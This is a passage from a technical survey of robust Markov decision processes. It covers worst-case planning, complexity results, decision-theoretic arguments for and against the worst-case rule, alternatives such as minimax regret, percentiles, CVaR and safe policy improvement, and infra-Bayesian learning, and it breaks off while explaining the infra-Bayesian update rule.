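Wang and colleagues show that once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model, nature can give any outcome the model allows a probability of 1. The planner then prepares for the worst possible path, and the estimated probabilities matter only in whether they are zero. In the example, where the smallest probability is 0.1, this happens at δ = 2.3.

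### When nature can't see the action

In an sa-rectangular set, nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each action in each state. In an s-rectangular set, nature still chooses independently in each state, but it must choose the transition probabilities for all the actions there together. Its choice can depend on the policy but not on which action is drawn, so randomising over actions can improve the worst-case result.

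In Grand-Clément's example, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Suppose p can be anything from 0 to 1. A planner that always takes the first action gets nothing if p = 0, and one that always takes the second gets nothing if p = 1. Tossing a fair coin at every visit gives an even chance of the good state whatever p is, and the return is 2.37 at γ = 0.9. If the two probabilities could vary independently, both would be zero in the worst case, and tossing a coin would also get nothing.

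The robust Bellman equation still holds for convex s-rectangular sets, with a maximum over random mixtures of actions, and some stationary policy is still optimal. But the inner problem no longer splits into one calculation per action, and the best mixture can have irrational probabilities. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and γ = 1/2, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.732.

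### How long it takes

A general-purpose linear programming solver can find nature's worst response in an L1 set, but its running time can grow with the cube of the number of states, and the planner must solve this problem for every state and action in every pass. Ho and colleagues' 2018 algorithm needs little more than a sort, so for S next states the work per action grows like S log S, compared with S for an ordinary backup. In their tests, their methods were over 1,000 times faster than the commercial solver Gurobi on small problems, and the gap was wider on larger ones. Those tests compare two ways of doing robust planning, so the growth rates are better evidence that robust planning with these sets need not take much more computation than ordinary planning.

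In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) break each backup into a few simpler problems. Each problem is to find, among the distributions that lower an action's value to a given level, the one closest to the estimate. They report that their methods are often slower than ordinary planning by only a logarithmic factor. The result covers sets that limit the sum of the different actions' deviations, measured by 1-norms, 2-norms or divergences such as Kullback-Leibler. It does not cover ellipsoids that tie the actions together, or models in which a few hidden factors determine all the probabilities.

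A stricter question is how fast an algorithm can find the exact answer. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, no matter how many digits the probabilities have. Ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor have had such an algorithm since 2011. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved the same for sa-rectangular sets that limit the largest error in any single probability. They also found an oversight in an earlier claim of a polynomial bound, which relied on turning the problem into a game with one move for each corner of the uncertainty set. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states.

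*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026), by a group that shares several members with the first, extended the result to L1 sets and improved the L∞ bound by a factor of the number of states. It also showed that, for any compact sa-rectangular set, the number of rounds of policy iteration is at most proportional to the number of states, times the number of actions, times log(1−γ)/log γ. Although the discount factor γ is treated as fixed, this bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1, since the last term is about 22 at γ = 0.9, 458 at γ = 0.99 and 6,900 at γ = 0.999. Policy iteration may stop long before it reaches the bound.

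Exact planning appears harder for L2 sets. Nature's best response can involve square roots, so finding an exact answer can require deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers reaches a given whole number. Computer scientists have looked for a polynomial algorithm for that problem since 1976 without finding one. The second group proved that exact planning with L2 sets is at least as hard, and that the other whole-number exponents above 1 lead to similar problems with higher roots. This matters little for most planners, because value iteration still gets as close to the exact answer as they need.

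Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, considered sets described by any list of linear inequalities, and let the discount factor vary with the problem. They asked how hard it is to decide whether some policy has a worst-case return above a given threshold. For sa-rectangular sets the question is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed policy in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets they showed only that the question can be decided with a polynomial amount of memory. They also proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for robust planning would give one for parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time in this setting, so robust planning may be harder in principle. The theorem doesn't prove that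 it is, because someone may yet find a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games.

### The case for the worst-case rule

A rule's speed doesn't justify using it if it gives the wrong answers. People who defend the worst-case rule on principle usually begin with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball, a player chooses between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. Many people choose red. The player then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Many of the same people choose black or yellow.

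No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. Someone who prefers red in the first pair should think that black has a probability below 1/3. In the second pair, yellow wins either way, so the choice is again between red and black, and choosing black implies a probability above 1/3. The worst-case rule fits both choices, which favor known odds over unknown ones. The probability of black lies somewhere between 0 and 2/3, so in the worst case the bet on red is worth $33 and the bet on black is worth nothing. In the second pair, red or yellow is worth $33 in the worst case, and black or yellow is worth $67 whatever the urn contains.

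Of course, a common choice can still be a mistake. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule a firmer footing in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). They considered options whose prizes depend on unknown facts, and let a planner mix options with a coin or some other device whose odds it knows. They then asked what follows if the planner's preferences satisfy six axioms:

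- The planner can compare any two options, and its preferences don't go round in circles.
- If the planner prefers f to g, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure prize.
- No option is infinitely good or bad. If f beats g and g beats h, then a small enough chance of ending up with h instead of f still leaves the planner better off than with g, and a small enough chance of f doesn't make h better than g.
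- If f gives at least as good a prize as g whatever the facts turn out to be, the planner likes f at least as much.
- If the planner is indifferent between f and g, it likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either.
- The planner isn't indifferent between all options.

They proved that a planner's preferences satisfy all six axioms exactly when there is a utility scale and a credal set (a closed convex set of probability distributions) such that the planner ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Most of the axioms also hold for a Bayesian, but a Bayesian would extend the second to mixtures with any third option, including one whose prize depends on the unknown facts. With that extension, the credal set shrinks to a single distribution.

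Defenders of the rule reject the extension because mixing can remove ignorance of the odds. Suppose an urn contains only red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a player is indifferent between betting on either color. If the player tosses a fair coin to choose the color, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. A planner that prefers known odds will choose the coin toss over either bet, as the fifth axiom allows. The coin in Grand-Clément's example helps for the same reason.

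The theorem supports the form of the rule but doesn't determine which set a planner should use. The credal set is derived from the planner's own preferences, and the axioms don't connect it to a confidence interval or an L1 budget. A planner could satisfy all six axioms with a set so wide that it never takes any risk, or with a set containing a single distribution, which would make the planner Bayesian.

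### Acting on a model nobody believes

Bayesians reply that the worst-case planner does act on a belief, and often a strange one. The proof of the robust Bellman equation showed that the robust policy is optimal for the single model P*. In the safe-or-risky choice, a planner with the interval [0.5, 0.9] behaves exactly like one who is sure that p is 0.5. Christopher Sims made this argument in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), when macroeconomists were starting to apply worst-case methods to monetary policy. He argued that if a rule amounts to acting on a particular belief, policymakers should ask whether that belief is reasonable, because a policy based on an absurd belief has little to recommend it.

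The belief also depends on which outcome pays. If the same planner is offered a bet that pays 10 when the risky action fails, the worst value of p is 0.9, so the bet is worth 1. The planner therefore values a bet on success as if success had a probability of 0.5, and a bet on failure as if failure had a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are inconsistent, because they add up to only 0.6. A defender of the rule would answer that the missing 0.4 measures ignorance, and that the planner correctly values the two bets held together at 10.

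Rectangular sets make Sims's objection more serious. P* takes the worst distribution for every state and action at once. Each may be plausible alone, but the combination can be very unlikely. If a planner has estimated twenty probabilities from separate data, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all twenty err in the harmful direction is about one in a million.

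However, the duality has a limit that counts in favor of the worst-case planner. The robust policy is a best reply to P*, but other best replies may not be robust. In the coin-tossing example, nature chooses p = 1/2. Always taking the first action earns nothing if p is 0, but someone who believed p was 1/2 would be indifferent between doing that and tossing the coin, so the belief doesn't explain why the planner tosses the coin.

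Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whose work Sims had in mind, answer that the worst-case model was never meant as a belief. In *Robustness* (2008), they describe a decision maker who keeps the nominal model as the best guess but suspects that it is wrong in ways too numerous to put a prior on. The decision maker uses the worst-case model to find a decision that holds up reasonably well across all these possible errors. Hansen and Sargent accept that the worst-case model should not be absurd, and they test it by calculating how often a statistician would be wrong when using the available data to tell whether the nominal or the worst-case model is true. If the statistician would almost never be wrong, the data have already ruled out the worst-case model, and the set is too large.

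For the risky action, with a nominal p of 0.7 and a worst case of 0.5, the statistician would be wrong about 26% of the time after ten trials, weighting both models equally. That is too little evidence to call 0.5 absurd. After a hundred trials the error is about 2%, and a planner who still guards against 0.5 is ignoring the data. The test also works for rare events. Suppose a machine has a nominal breakdown probability of zero, and the data cover 100 steps. For a worst case of 1% per step, the error is about 18%, so the planner should guard against it. For a worst case of 5%, the error is about 0.3%, so the planner can dismiss it.

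This answers the charge of absurdity, as long as the planner tests the whole model rather than one probability at a time, but a Bayesian could still object. At γ = 0.99, a 1% chance of breakdown at each step cuts the value of a machine that earns 1 per step from 100 to about 50. If the data can't rule out that chance, Hansen and Sargent's decision maker would give up the machine for a certain income of 0.6 per step, however unlikely the chance seemed beforehand. A Bayesian with long experience of similar machines may think a chance that high very unlikely, and would then object to the trade.

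## Limiting the caution: regret, percentiles, risk measures and baselines

A planner may accept that one estimate is not enough but still not want to give up a machine estimated to be worth 100 because it would be worth 50 under a model that the data almost rule out. Several rules give some protection against bad models while sacrificing less value than worst-case planning does. Some change what the planner compares. Others ignore or discount the least likely models, which requires a probability distribution over the models.

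### Minimax regret

The regret of a policy under a model is the amount by which its return falls short of the best return attainable under that model. A minimax-regret planner picks the policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set U is smallest:

min over π of [ max over P in U of ( max over π′ of R(π′,P) − R(π,P) ) ]

(Researchers who study learning agents use the same word for the total loss an agent incurs while it learns.)

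In the machine example, a guaranteed income of 0.6 per step is worth 60. A planner who takes the income loses 40 if the machine would never have broken. A planner who keeps the machine loses about 10 if it has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. The minimax-regret planner therefore keeps the machine.

In the safe-or-risky choice, the safe action falls short of the best action by 3 if p is 0.9, and the risky action falls short by 1 if p is 0.5, so the planner takes the risk. It can reduce its largest regret by randomising. If it takes the risk with probability q, its regret is 3(1 − q) when p is 0.9 and q when p is 0.5. The two are equal at q = 3/4, which limits its regret to 0.75 whatever p is. In exchange, its worst-case return drops from 6 to 5.25, or to 5 if it always takes the risk.

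Both ends of the interval now affect the decision. A planner that doesn't randomise takes the risk whenever the midpoint of the interval is above the break-even point of 0.6, so a higher upper end can change its decision. A model under which every policy does badly has little influence, because no policy does much worse than the best one under that model.

Oddly, though, adding an option can change this rule's choice even when the planner doesn't take that option. Suppose the planner can also take a bet that pays 20 when the risky action fails, so that its expected return is 10 if p is 0.5 and 2 if p is 0.9. For a planner that doesn't randomise, the largest regret is now 4 for the safe action, 5 for the risky one and 7 for the new bet, so the planner switches from the risky action to the safe one. This never happens under the worst-case rule, because a policy's worst-case return doesn't depend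 on the other options.

### Why regret resists dynamic programming

The robust Bellman equation works because the worst-case transition probabilities can be chosen separately in each state. But regret compares the planner's policy with the best policy for the model, and the probabilities chosen in one state can affect the returns of both.

Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example that shows the trouble, with a discount factor of 1/2. From the start, the process moves to a state c with probability x and otherwise to a state worth 2. From c, one policy goes back to the start and tries again, while the other gives up and gets nothing more. Their returns are (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and 1 − x. Trying again is never worse, so the regret of giving up is the difference,

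x(1 − x) / (4 − x)

If x can be anything from 0 to 1, this regret is zero at both ends, because the process never reaches c at x = 0 and never reaches the good state at x = 1. The regret peaks at about 0.07, when x = 4 − 2√3 ≈ 0.54. Both policies have their worst return at x = 1, so a planner that checked only the extremes of nature's choices would find no regret in giving up.

Engelen and colleagues proved that finding the smallest possible maximum regret is NP-hard and coNP-hard, even for sa-rectangular sets. Unless P equals NP, a planner can't check in polynomial time whether a given policy's regret stays below a threshold, though the same check for worst-case return takes polynomial time.

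Regret does have a Bellman equation when the model is known. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, derived one for problems in which an agent pays costs until it reaches a goal. They define an action's gap as the extra expected cost of taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start. A policy's regret is then the gap of its action now plus its average regret from the next state:

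reg(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ gap(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) reg(s′) ]

To plan for a set of models, they let nature pick a model at every step to maximise this quantity, and they solve the resulting game by value iteration. They originally claimed that the method was exact for sa-rectangular sets. Rigter (2023) withdraws the claim in a doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, and presents the method as an approximation. The gap depends on the optimal costs from the next state onwards, which depend on the whole model. When nature switches models between steps, the method can therefore compare one step with the best policy for one model and the next step with the best policy for another. The method still gives an upper bound on regret, because nature can also keep to one model.

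The bound can be loose when the unknown probabilities are linked. Suppose the safe-or-risky choice comes up twice with the same p, and a planner takes the safe action first and the risky one second. Its regret is at most 3 for any single p. But if p is allowed to be 0.9 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, the calculated regret is 3 + 1 = 4. Rigter and colleagues reduce this error by holding the model fixed for n steps at a time. Doubling n never makes the best attainable bound worse, but the time to plan each n-step block can grow exponentially with the number of states the agent can reach in it.

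They tested the method on three problems with linked uncertainties: choosing a patient's treatment over several days, crossing a disaster area with swamps and obstacles in unknown places, and steering an underwater glider through the Norwegian Sea under twelve hourly forecasts of the currents. The method generally had a lower maximum regret than a plan based on the averaged model, the robust policy, and an earlier approximation to regret. An exact search over stationary deterministic policies came closest, but it couldn't finish the medical problem within the ten-minute limit, and the new method beat it when n was large enough. In the glider problem, the methods' results overlapped more on models the planner had not seen. The withdrawn claim doesn't undermine these results, because it concerned sets without linked uncertainties. But the tests measured the quantity that the new method minimises,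 so some advantage was to be expected.

Regret is large partly because the planner commits to one policy. Engelen and colleagues propose preparing several policies in advance and choosing among them once data arrive. In their example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1, and a calibration c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². If the planner must pick one of nine evenly spaced calibrations from 0 to 1, the best choice is 1/2, with a maximum regret of 1/4. Having 0, 1/2 and 1 available reduces the maximum regret to 1/16. These figures assume that the planner always finds the best policy in the portfolio, and they exclude any losses incurred while finding it.

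In a simulated data centre, the estimated maximum regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. The highest possible return was 2,080, so even the single policy's regret was less than 1% of that. With ten policies, the selection method identified the best one within 10,000 trials in only about half the runs, but the policy it recommended was usually almost as good.

### Percentiles

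A planner with a probability distribution over models can decide to ignore the worst few per cent of them. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor developed this percentile criterion for MDPs in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). The planner sets a tolerance δ and looks for the policy with the highest return y that it can expect to reach with probability 1 − δ:

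max over π and y of y, such that Pr[ R(π,P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the planner's belief about P after seeing the data. A tolerance of 5% is common, according to *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019).

Suppose every value of p in [0.5, 0.9] is equally likely. With a 10% tolerance, the planner assumes p is at least 0.54, values the risky action at 5.4 and rejects it. With a 30% tolerance, it assumes p is at least 0.62, values the action at 6.2 and takes it. The decision switches at a tolerance of 25%. With no tolerance, the rule becomes the worst-case rule, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out.

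The criterion doesn't account for how bad the ignored models are. Suppose a planner gives a 4% probability to a model in which the machine breaks on the first step, and otherwise expects it to run forever. The machine's value at a 5% tolerance is then the full 100. The ranking is the same whether the breakdown loses the owner some income or burns down the factory.

Delage and Mannor proved that the percentile problem is NP-hard in general. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two easier cases. If only the rewards are uncertain and they have a Gaussian belief, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. If the transition probabilities have Dirichlet beliefs, the planner can optimise an approximation to the expected return, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the amount of data.

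Another approach is to build an uncertainty set that contains the true model with probability 1 − δ under the planner's belief, and find the robust policy for that set. The worst-case return is a valid answer to the percentile problem, but it can be much too low. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with one action and three outcomes that pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution with weights of 10, 10 and 1, and δ is 20%. The L1 set allows a distance of up to 0.277 from the average belief, so the worst-case model moves about 0.14 of the probability from a good outcome to the bad one. That lowers the expected return from 0.19 to about 0.02. Calculating the percentile directly gives about 0.15 (the paper reports 0.17).

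The planner's guarantee was set at 80% but holds with a probability of about 98%. The L1 set protects against errors in every direction, including errors in how probability is split between the two outcomes with the same reward. Most of that protection is useless here, and it makes the set larger than necessary.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, so it depends on how bad those cases are. If p is uniform on [0.5, 0.9], the worst 30% of models have p between 0.5 and 0.62, so the risky action's CVaR at 30% is 5.6. A CVaR planner rejects this action, although a percentile planner with the same tolerance takes it.

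| Level | Risky action, percentile | Risky action, CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The CVaR planner takes the risk only at levels above 50%. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, 7, and it approaches the worst case, 5, as the level approaches zero.

A planner can also apply CVaR to the randomness of outcomes. Suppose p is known to be 0.7 and the planner plays once. The worst half of the outcomes consists of all the failures, with probability 0.3, and enough successes to make up the other 0.2. The average return over this half is 0.2 × 10 / 0.5 = 4. The expected return is also 4 if nature can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 2, so long as the total stays at one, because nature then doubles the chance of failure to 0.6. In general, CVaR at level α equals the worst-case average when nature can multiply each outcome's probability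 by up to 1/α.

Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone extended this to MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). For a given policy, the outcome is a whole path through the states, and nature can multiply the probability of each path by up to 1/α. The probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities, so any such change is a product of one factor per step. A policy's CVaR is therefore its worst-case expected return when nature can distort every transition, provided that the product of the factors along any path never exceeds 1/α.

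The limited budget makes this opponent much weaker than one that can choose the worst probabilities everywhere. Suppose an accident happens only if two independent safeguards both fail, each with probability 10%, so its true chance is 1%. If the opponent may multiply each failure probability by 10, both failures become certain and so does the accident. If the product of the two factors may not exceed 10, the opponent can make one failure certain and leave the other alone, or raise both to about 32%. Either way, the chance of an accident is 10%. The budget therefore partly answers the complaint that rectangular sets let everything go wrong at once.

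The equivalence depends on the nominal model. Nature can only multiply that model's probabilities, so a CVaR planner, like one with a Kullback-Leibler set, ignores any breakdown that has zero probability under the nominal model.

Computing the best policy is also harder than evaluating one. The planner must track how much of nature's budget is left, which adds a continuous variable to the state. Chow and colleagues used value iteration on this larger problem, but Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the method can miss the best policy however finely the planner divides the budget. Rigter applies CVaR to the return of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, so one measure covers both uncertainty about the model and chance within it.

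### Improving on the policy in use

Most organisations that consider a new policy already have an old one, and they want to know whether switching could make things worse. A worst-case return doesn't show this. Suppose a firm has been taking the risky action, and the robust planner recommends the safe one because it raises the guaranteed return from 5 to 6. After switching, the firm earns 1 less per play than before if p is 0.7, and 3 less if p is 0.9.

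A cautious firm could switch only when the new policy's worst-case return is higher than the old policy's estimated return. That would prevent the mistake, but it would also block some sure improvements. Suppose the firm keeps taking the risky action but can save 1 per play, whatever p is, by changing its supplier. The old policy returns between 5 and 9, and the new one between 6 and 10. The new policy's worst case of 6 is below the old policy's estimated 7, so the firm rejects a change that would help under every model.

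Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow avoid this in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) by comparing the two policies under the same model. If π_B is the baseline, meaning the policy in use, the objective is

max over π of [ min over P in U of ( R(π,P) − R(π_B,P) ) ]

The planner can always keep the baseline, so the best value is never below zero. If the true model is in U, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Changing the supplier scores 1, so the firm makes the change. The rule can preserve a poor baseline as well as a good one. In the original safe-or-risky choice, a firm that takes the risk keeps taking it, because switching could leave it 3 worse off, and a firm that plays safe stays safe, because switching could leave it 1 worse off.

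This objective is also NP-hard, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues propose an approximate algorithm. Engelen and colleagues trace the difficulty to uncertain transitions that the two policies being compared share. If the policies share none in an sa-rectangular model, nature can choose transitions that hurt one independently of those that help the other, and a planner can find the largest gap between their values in polynomial time. If they share some, checking whether the gap stays below a threshold is coNP-hard, even when the process never returns to an earlier state.

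*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced a simpler method, which departs from the baseline only where there is enough data. The planner sets a minimum number of observations for each state and action. If an action has fewer in a given state, the new policy chooses it there exactly as often as the baseline does. The planner uses the nominal model to choose among the other actions. With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline, and the margin shrinks as the required number of observations grows.

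Suppose a firm's baseline policy is to play safe, and it has data from ten trials of the risky action, seven of them successful. If the planner requires at least twenty trials before departing from the baseline, the firm keeps playing safe, but with a minimum of ten, the planner uses the estimated success rate of 0.7 and takes the risk. This method is much easier to compute than a robust comparison, since the planner solves an ordinary MDP with part of the policy fixed. But the planner has to know how the baseline behaves, and it can't try anything new where data are scarce.

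### Choosing among equally robust policies

Several policies can have the same worst-case return, and the worst-case rule doesn't distinguish between them. If the safe action returned 5 instead of 6, it would tie with the risky one in the worst case. A worst-case planner could then choose either, even though the risky action would be better for every p above 0.5.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes breaking such ties by choosing a robust policy that no other policy strictly dominates. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in U and better under at least one. The paper calls a policy best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it, and proves that a robust best-effort policy always exists when U is s-rectangular.

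In their example, an agent wants to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per visit. One action moves it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Under the worst model, ξ is 0 and neither action reaches the state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. Under every other model, the second action is better. At γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, it returns 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first action.

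Comparing policies under every model would take too long, so the algorithm narrows the choice in stages:

1. Find all the policies with the highest worst-case return. If there is only one, stop.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest return under the most favourable model. If one remains, stop.
3. If there is still a tie, calculate in each state how fast the return rises as the model moves from the worst case towards the best case. Keep the actions with the steepest rise.
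4. If that isn't enough, make the same comparison at the best-case model and keep the actions whose return falls most slowly as the model gets worse.

The second stage repeats the robust planning computation over fewer actions, but assumes the most favorable transition model instead of the worst one. It therefore less than doubles the work.

Abate and colleagues tested this on grids in which an agent can slip and stay where it is. Each direction has two actions with the same worst-case chance of slipping, but one may have a lower chance. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, tended to pick whichever action came first in its input. On a grid with 10,000 states, it chose the better action in 21% to 85% of states, depending on the order of the actions. Adding the second stage raised this to 100% and increased the running time from about 50 seconds to about 57. In a separate program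 for s-rectangular sets, comparing the rates of change instead added less than 10% to the running time.

Every state on these grids contained a tie, so the tests can't show how often ties occur in practice. Exact ties between different actions are probably unusual when probabilities come from data. Near-ties should be more common, and a planner might give up a hundredth of its worst-case return for a large gain elsewhere. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work.

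### The robust planner's reply

A robust planner can adopt the best-effort rule without lowering its worst-case return. The other rules can reduce that return. Minimax regret lowers the guaranteed return in the safe-or-risky choice from 6 to 5.25 or less. A planner that needs 6 to pay its debts may then default, even though no policy could have earned much more under the same model. Rules that compare a new policy with the old one guarantee no more than the old policy's worst-case return plus any provable improvement, so a firm that starts with a floor of 5 may stay there.

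Percentiles and CVaR need probabilities, which robust planning is meant to avoid. With a 30% tolerance, the percentile planner values the risky action exactly as a worst-case planner with the interval [0.62, 0.9] for p would. If there is good reason to believe that p is at least 0.62, the robust planner can use that interval too, and will also choose the risky action. Otherwise, the extra 1.2 in the percentile planner's lower bound comes entirely from its prior.

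## Worst-case agents that keep learning

A robust planner can narrow its uncertainty set when it has good reason to, usually because it has new data. But new data can't correct an agent whose candidate models never included the true one, like the Bayesian planner whose prior for p left out the true value.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel think that any agent acting in the real world is in this position, because the world is too complicated for any model the agent could hold. Their theory of how such an agent should learn is called infra-Bayesianism. Filan (2021), who interviewed Kosoy about it, credits both with the original series of posts. The opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, presents the theory as a solution to the problem of Bayesian priors that leave out the truth.

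### Hypotheses with gaps

Learning theorists call a problem realizable if one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. An exact Markov model would need an astronomical number of states, and the world's computational complexity is far beyond the agent's own.

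The problem is harder when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. If Alice plays such a strategy, none of Bob's hypotheses describes her.

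The proposed remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe the environment only partly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of distributions over outcomes, instead of a single distribution. Nature may pick any distribution in the set, change its pick every round, and react to the agent's past actions. Unlike the robust planner described so far, which knows its uncertainty set, the agent tries to learn which of many hypotheses holds while guarding against the worst case within it.

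*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average number of trips they make in total is fixed, and so is the average traffic on a third road that crosses both routes, but the city knows neither average. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and even the lights. A hypothesis therefore consists of the two averages, and nature chooses the split. The city can learn the averages from experience and set the lights for the worst split they allow.

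The agent still needs a true hypothesis among its candidates, but this requirement is much easier to meet when hypotheses can have gaps. Several hypotheses can also be true at once. If an action always pays 0.6 on average, then "at least 0.3" and "at least 0.5" are both true, and the second is more useful.

### Robust regret

Kosoy's thesis studies bandits, which are decision problems without states. In each round the agent picks an action, called an arm, and sees an outcome that determines its reward. Let M(a) be the credal set that hypothesis M assigns to arm a. The worst-case value of M is the most that the agent could guarantee itself per round if it knew M:

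V(M) = max over a of [ min over P in M(a) of E_P[r] ]

If M is true, the robust regret after T rounds is

T · V(M) − E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

A bound on robust regret must hold for everything nature may do under M. The regret is measured against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which can be far below the reward that the best policy for the true model would get.

A two-arm example from Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, shows the difference. Each arm pays 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The worst-case value is 0.4, which the agent can guarantee by always pulling the second arm. Suppose it does so 100 times, and the probabilities happen to stay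 constant:

| True probabilities (first arm, second arm) | Expected reward | Regret against the best arm | Robust regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.4 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 80 | 0 | −40 |

In the second row, the agent earns 30 less than it could have, but its robust regret is zero. It would keep pulling the second arm even after seeing the first pay more often for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that whatever sets the probabilities could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payout once the agent switches.

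Aryal and colleagues also report that the worst-case agent has a smaller maximum loss than a Bayesian one. It loses at most 0.3 per round relative to the best arm, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of a single pair of probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against false certainty than against averaging over possible probabilities.

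Kosoy accepts that robust regret is a weaker standard in exchange for weaker assumptions. A stricter standard may be unachievable. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, for some robust MDPs, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

So far the agent in the example has had nothing to learn, because it knew the intervals. Now suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, under which the first arm gives a reward with a probability of at least 0.5. If that is true, the agent should earn at least 0.5 per round from the first arm, so it starts there. It stays unless its average reward falls clearly below 0.5, in which case it rejects the second hypothesis and moves to the second arm. By then it has earned nearly 0.5 per round, more than the 0.4 that the first hypothesis guarantees, so trying the first arm has not added to its robust regret.

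The agent can be slow to leave the first arm. If that arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 for 100 rounds and 0.3 after that, the average reward takes another 100 rounds to fall to 0.5. The second arm would have been better in each of those later rounds, but the total reward over all 200 is still as high as the second hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low robust regret for every hypothesis receives, on average, at least about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

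### Keeping to the plan

An agent that learns must update its credal set. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and then taking the worst case over the results, can make the agent abandon its best plan halfway through even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Someone draws a ball and tells the player only whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the player gets $100. Otherwise, the player bets on red or black and gets $100 for a correct guess. Before the draw, planning to bet on red is equivalent to Ellsberg's bet on red or yellow, which is worth $33 in the worst case. Planning to bet on black is equivalent to his bet on black or yellow, which is worth $67, so the player plans to bet on black.

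Now the player learns that the ball isn't yellow. By Bayes' rule, the probability of red is now somewhere between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, red is worth $33 and black is worth nothing, so the player switches to red.

The infra-Bayesian rule prevents the switch by keeping an account of the branches that the observation has ruled out. Each member of the credal set becomes a pair (m, c), where m assigns weights to the possible histories and c is a constant called the offset. Under this pair, a plan is worth its return summed over the histories with weights m, plus c. When the agent makes an observation, the rule does three things:

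1. It sets m to zero on every history that the observation contradicts and leaves the other weights as they were.
2. It adds to c the expected return that the plan would have earned on the contradicted histories.
3. It shifts and rescales all the values together, so that a certain return of 0 is worth 0 and a certain return of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't affect which plan is best.

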